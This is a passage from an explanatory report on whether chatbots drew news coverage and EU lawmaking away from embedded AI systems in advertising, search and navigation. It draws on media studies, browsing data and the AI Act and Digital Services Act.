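It would have to be much larger than most of the experiments above. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is

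people per group = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the share of people who would normally answer correctly and d is the change to detect. If half of people know that arrival times depend on other drivers' speeds, detecting a change of 5 percentage points takes about 1,600 people per group. If only half of the people with access actually use the chatbot, the average change falls to 2.5 points and the number rises to 6,400.

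People who have had little contact with chatbots are also getting harder to find. Researchers could instead pay regular users to stop using them for a month, but those users would still remember what they had learned.

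## How news coverage and law-making divide their attention

People learn about AI from the news as well as from using it. News about AI multiplied after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and much of the new coverage mentioned chatbots. The share of AI news about advertising, search and navigation could therefore have fallen a lot even if the number of articles about them did not. Some stories about these systems also discuss privacy or "the algorithm" without using the term "AI". Similarly, most of the European rules for these systems are in laws on platforms, privacy and competition rather than in the AI Act.

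### AI news before ChatGPT

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or research (Oxford Internet Institute, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, 2018). Industry also supplied more of the sources than any other group. This focus probably reduces coverage of embedded systems, since an advertising auction that has run every day for years gives reporters no launch to write about.

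German coverage was broader but still had little on these systems. *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022) analysed 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 that had "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title or opening paragraph. It used topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together and people then name each group. One of the 25 topics was social media, but none was named for advertising, search or navigation. Some articles on these subjects may fall under broader topics, such as "mobility" or "AI economy". Still, if embedded systems were barely in German AI news, chatbots can't have pushed them out of it.

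Coverage also depended heavily on events. It rose around the time the German government published its AI strategy, fell when the pandemic began, and recovered in 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

### The surge after November 2022

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after. They searched 18 of the most visited English-language news sites and kept 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. Software labelled the situations described in each sentence about AI and the role of each person or thing in them. In a sentence about artists warning against AI images, for example, the situation is a warning and the artists are the speakers.

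| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Mentions of AI per article | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Articles with language about danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| References to pictures and other artworks | 527 | 2,714 |
| Share of all labelled references | 1.08% | 0.73% |

The paper's abstract describes a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly averages rose a little over sixfold. Even that figure may be slightly too high, because the articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent ones.

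The last two rows show why share and volume need separate measures. Image generators had been in the news since the summer of 2022. After ChatGPT's release, their share of the references fell by about a third, but the number of references to them rose fivefold.

At most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT. It mostly appeared in sentences about communication, such as answering a request, while "AI" appeared in a much wider range of roles, and these changed little. Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT added new meanings to "AI" without replacing the old ones. They also noticed writers using the two terms interchangeably, so readers may still have come to associate AI mainly with chatbots.

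Search engines were part of this surge because people could now chat with them, not because of how they rank links. Online news sites began to cover ChatGPT heavily in January and February 2023, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Around then, Microsoft put a ChatGPT-powered chatbot into Bing and Google announced its own chatbot.

Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, counted mainstream online articles about generative AI around the world. There were fewer than 1,000 a month throughout 2022 and about twelve times as many by June 2023, but the number had nearly halved by March 2025. They did not count articles about other kinds of AI, so we can't tell from their figures whether embedded systems got more coverage as a result of the decline.

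### Lost share or lost articles

*A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles from the AI pages of ten outlets, including Wired and TechCrunch. Most of the topics it tracked both before and after ChatGPT's release made up a smaller share of coverage afterwards, while the share for "natural language" grew. About 40% of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT.

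The outlets published about 155 AI articles a month from 2016 to November 2022, and more than 400 a month from then until July 2024. At those rates, a topic could lose 60% of its share and still get as many articles as before, so most of the older topics probably lost share without getting fewer articles. The paper doesn't establish this for advertising, search or navigation, and it wouldn't include an article about Google's rankings that an outlet had filed under "search" instead of "AI".

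In Brazilian AI news, companies like Google now seem to appear mainly as makers of new tools. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) sorts articles into 19 topics, the largest of which is AI at work. "Google" and "ChatGPT" were among the most typical words in the topic on new products and how-to guides, which had 632 articles. The paper also found that the articles most typical of each topic treated AI as a generic entity and lacked depth.

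### Stories about "the algorithm"

Studies that search for "AI" miss articles that use other words. In *Wie Deutschland über Algorithmen schreibt*, Fischer and Puschmann (2021) searched German media from 2005 to 2020 for articles about algorithms as well as AI. Everyday technologies such as social media and virtual assistants came up more often than medicine or education. Hustedt and Overdiek report in *Blinde Flecken beim Gemeinwohl* that the number of articles grew from 17 a month in 2010 to 498 a month in 2020.

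The Swiss results are similar. Attinger, Fahrni and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmen im schweizerischen öffentlichen Diskurs*, found that "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" were the main terms journalists used for such systems. Social media and technology companies came up especially often, with Facebook the most prominent. Embedded systems, at least those in social media, therefore seem to have received more coverage than AI news alone would suggest. Journalists used the word "algorithm" for them, as did many of the people interviewed about TikTok and Facebook.

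Privacy stories add to this coverage. How technology companies handled data and built algorithms repeatedly made headlines in 2018, according to Nieman Lab's *Algorithms and the Reflexive Turn*. One of the biggest stories was about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of Facebook users' data without their consent. Brennen and colleagues published their study of AI news the same year, and someone who read only the AI stories would have seen a very different picture of the industry.

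A news story can be about a product that uses machine learning without explaining the machine learning. Readers could learn from the Cambridge Analytica story that Facebook had let outsiders obtain their data, without learning that a model uses such data to estimate how likely they are to click an advertisement.

None of these studies measures how coverage of advertising, search and navigation changed after ChatGPT. Researchers would need to search for terms like "targeted ads", "search ranking" and "Google Maps" in articles from the same outlets before and after November 2022, and compare the results with all news, not just AI news.

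### What people see in their browsers

The number of articles published is also a poor guide to what people read. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) analyses nearly 2.5 million page visits made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to install software that tracked their browsing.

| During the month | Share of people |
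|---|---|
| Visited a page that mentioned AI | 93% |
| Ran a search that produced an AI summary | 58% |
| Visited a news page that mentioned AI | 52% |
| Visited any page focused on AI, including chatbots | 49% |
| Visited the website of an AI tool such as a chatbot | 13% |
| Searched for something related to AI | 10% |
| Visited a news article that discussed AI in depth | 8% |

People who visited a page focused on AI typically did so only three times in the month, and such pages made up less than 0.05% of all visits. Most people therefore came across AI as a label or a passing mention, and a sixfold increase in articles may have reached them mainly as more headlines.

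The researchers first searched for pages containing words from a long list, including "AI", "ChatGPT" and "algorithm". A trained classifier then picked out the pages that focused on AI. In a test, about 28% of the pages it picked mentioned AI only in passing, so the figures for in-depth pages are probably somewhat high. However, the study left out phone apps, where people may read more news and use chatbots more often.

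The method also picks up chatbots more readily than embedded systems, just as people do. Three-quarters of people visited a social media page that mentioned AI, and many of these were Facebook pages with a link to the Meta AI chatbot at the side. Machine learning models had also chosen the posts and advertisements on Facebook, but a page counted only if it contained one of the listed words. Chapekis and colleagues therefore measured how often people see references to AI rather than how often they use it.

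### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal regulated AI mainly by its purpose. It banned a few uses, placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and left most of the rest alone. It required chatbots to be identified as machines but had no rules for general-purpose models.

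EU governments were debating how to regulate general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, drafted an article for the AI Act that would have exempted most general-purpose AI. In May 2022, France, which chaired the Council next, proposed imposing obligations on it instead. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release.

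The visibility of chatbots probably affected how much attention lawmakers gave them. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed separate rules for "foundation models", such as those behind ChatGPT. These rules became one of the main points of dispute in the final negotiations that December, after France, Germany and Italy objected to binding duties.

The Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Companies must document these models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the company must also test it for such risks and report serious incidents. Meta's advertising model GEM probably falls outside these rules despite its size, because it only predicts how people respond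 to advertisements.

### What the Act requires of advertising, search and navigation

The Act imposes few duties on these three services. The main exception is recruitment, because AI systems that place targeted job advertisements are on the high-risk list. The 2021 proposal had already mentioned advertising vacancies. Companies with high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight.

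These duties could help with the kind of skew that Ali and colleagues found in Facebook's job advertisements, but it is unclear whether the duties cover a general delivery system like Meta's, which places job advertisements along with all the others. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to job advertising.

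The Act also bans AI that causes significant harm through manipulation, but its introductory text says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. In road traffic, the Act's high-risk list covers safety components used to manage traffic, which probably excludes an app that suggests routes to drivers.

This light treatment was partly deliberate. The Act's introductory text leaves the risks of AI models "embedded" in very large platforms and search engines mainly to the Digital Services Act.

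### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act came into force on 16 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release. It requires online platforms to explain the main factors their recommender systems use to suggest or order information. Platforms must also show who paid for each advertisement and the main factors that determined who would see it. They may not target advertisements by using sensitive data, such as religion or health, or by profiling children.

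Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, assess the risks of their systems and pay for a yearly independent audit. They must keep each advertisement in a public archive until a year after it was last shown. In April 2023, the Commission put Google Search, Bing and Google Maps on its first list of these services.

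| System | AI Act | Digital Services Act, for the largest services |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Must tell users it is AI, unless this is obvious | No duties specific to chatbots |
| Job advertisement | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Entry in a public archive |
| Most other advertisements | No specific duties | Entry in a public archive |
| Order of search results | No specific duties | Version without profiling, risk assessment |
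| Predicted arrival time | No specific duties | No specific duties |

Each entry in the archive must include the advertiser's main targeting choices and the number of people reached, but the law does not require a breakdown by sex or race. Auditors therefore could not count on it to reveal the skew between Ali and colleagues' lumber and cashier advertisements.

Navigation fits the law least well. A list of nearby cafés in Google Maps is clearly a recommendation, but a suggested route may not be.

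### Whether chatbots drew lawmakers away

The best evidence that general-purpose models drew lawmakers' attention away from recommender systems comes from the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms to the Act's list of high-risk systems. The final Act left them out but kept a chapter on general-purpose models. Negotiators had limited time and spent much of it on those models.

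But the Digital Services Act already covered these recommender systems, so negotiators had a good reason to drop the proposal. Parliament also made the proposal more than six months after ChatGPT's release, when news coverage of chatbots was near its peak, so its members had not forgotten about embedded systems.

Many of the rules for those systems are also older than ChatGPT. Since 2018, European privacy law has let people object to profiling for direct marketing. From July 2020, another EU regulation required search engines to describe the main factors in their rankings, which gave people like the yarn shop's owner some idea of how to improve their position. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 bars the largest search engines from favouring their own services and requires them to share search and click data with rivals. An American court later ordered Google to do something similar with its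 data.

Regulators have also used older, more general laws. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion under competition law for favouring its own shopping service in search results. In the United States, the Justice Department relied on the Fair Housing Act of 1968 in its case over Meta's housing advertisements.

European lawmakers continued to regulate advertising after ChatGPT's release. In March 2024, the EU adopted a regulation on political advertising that restricts the use of personal data to choose an audience or deliver advertisements to it. Advertisements that use these methods must come with an explanation of how the methods work, including whether AI was involved.

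Chatbots therefore did not make lawmakers ignore embedded systems, at least in Europe. Officials may still have spent less time enforcing the older laws because of chatbots, but a list of laws can't show whether they did.

The division between these laws could also reinforce people's tendency to call chatbots AI but not advertising systems. A chatbot must identify itself as AI if this isn't obvious, while the notice beside an ordinary advertisement can list age, location and interests without mentioning that a model learned from them.
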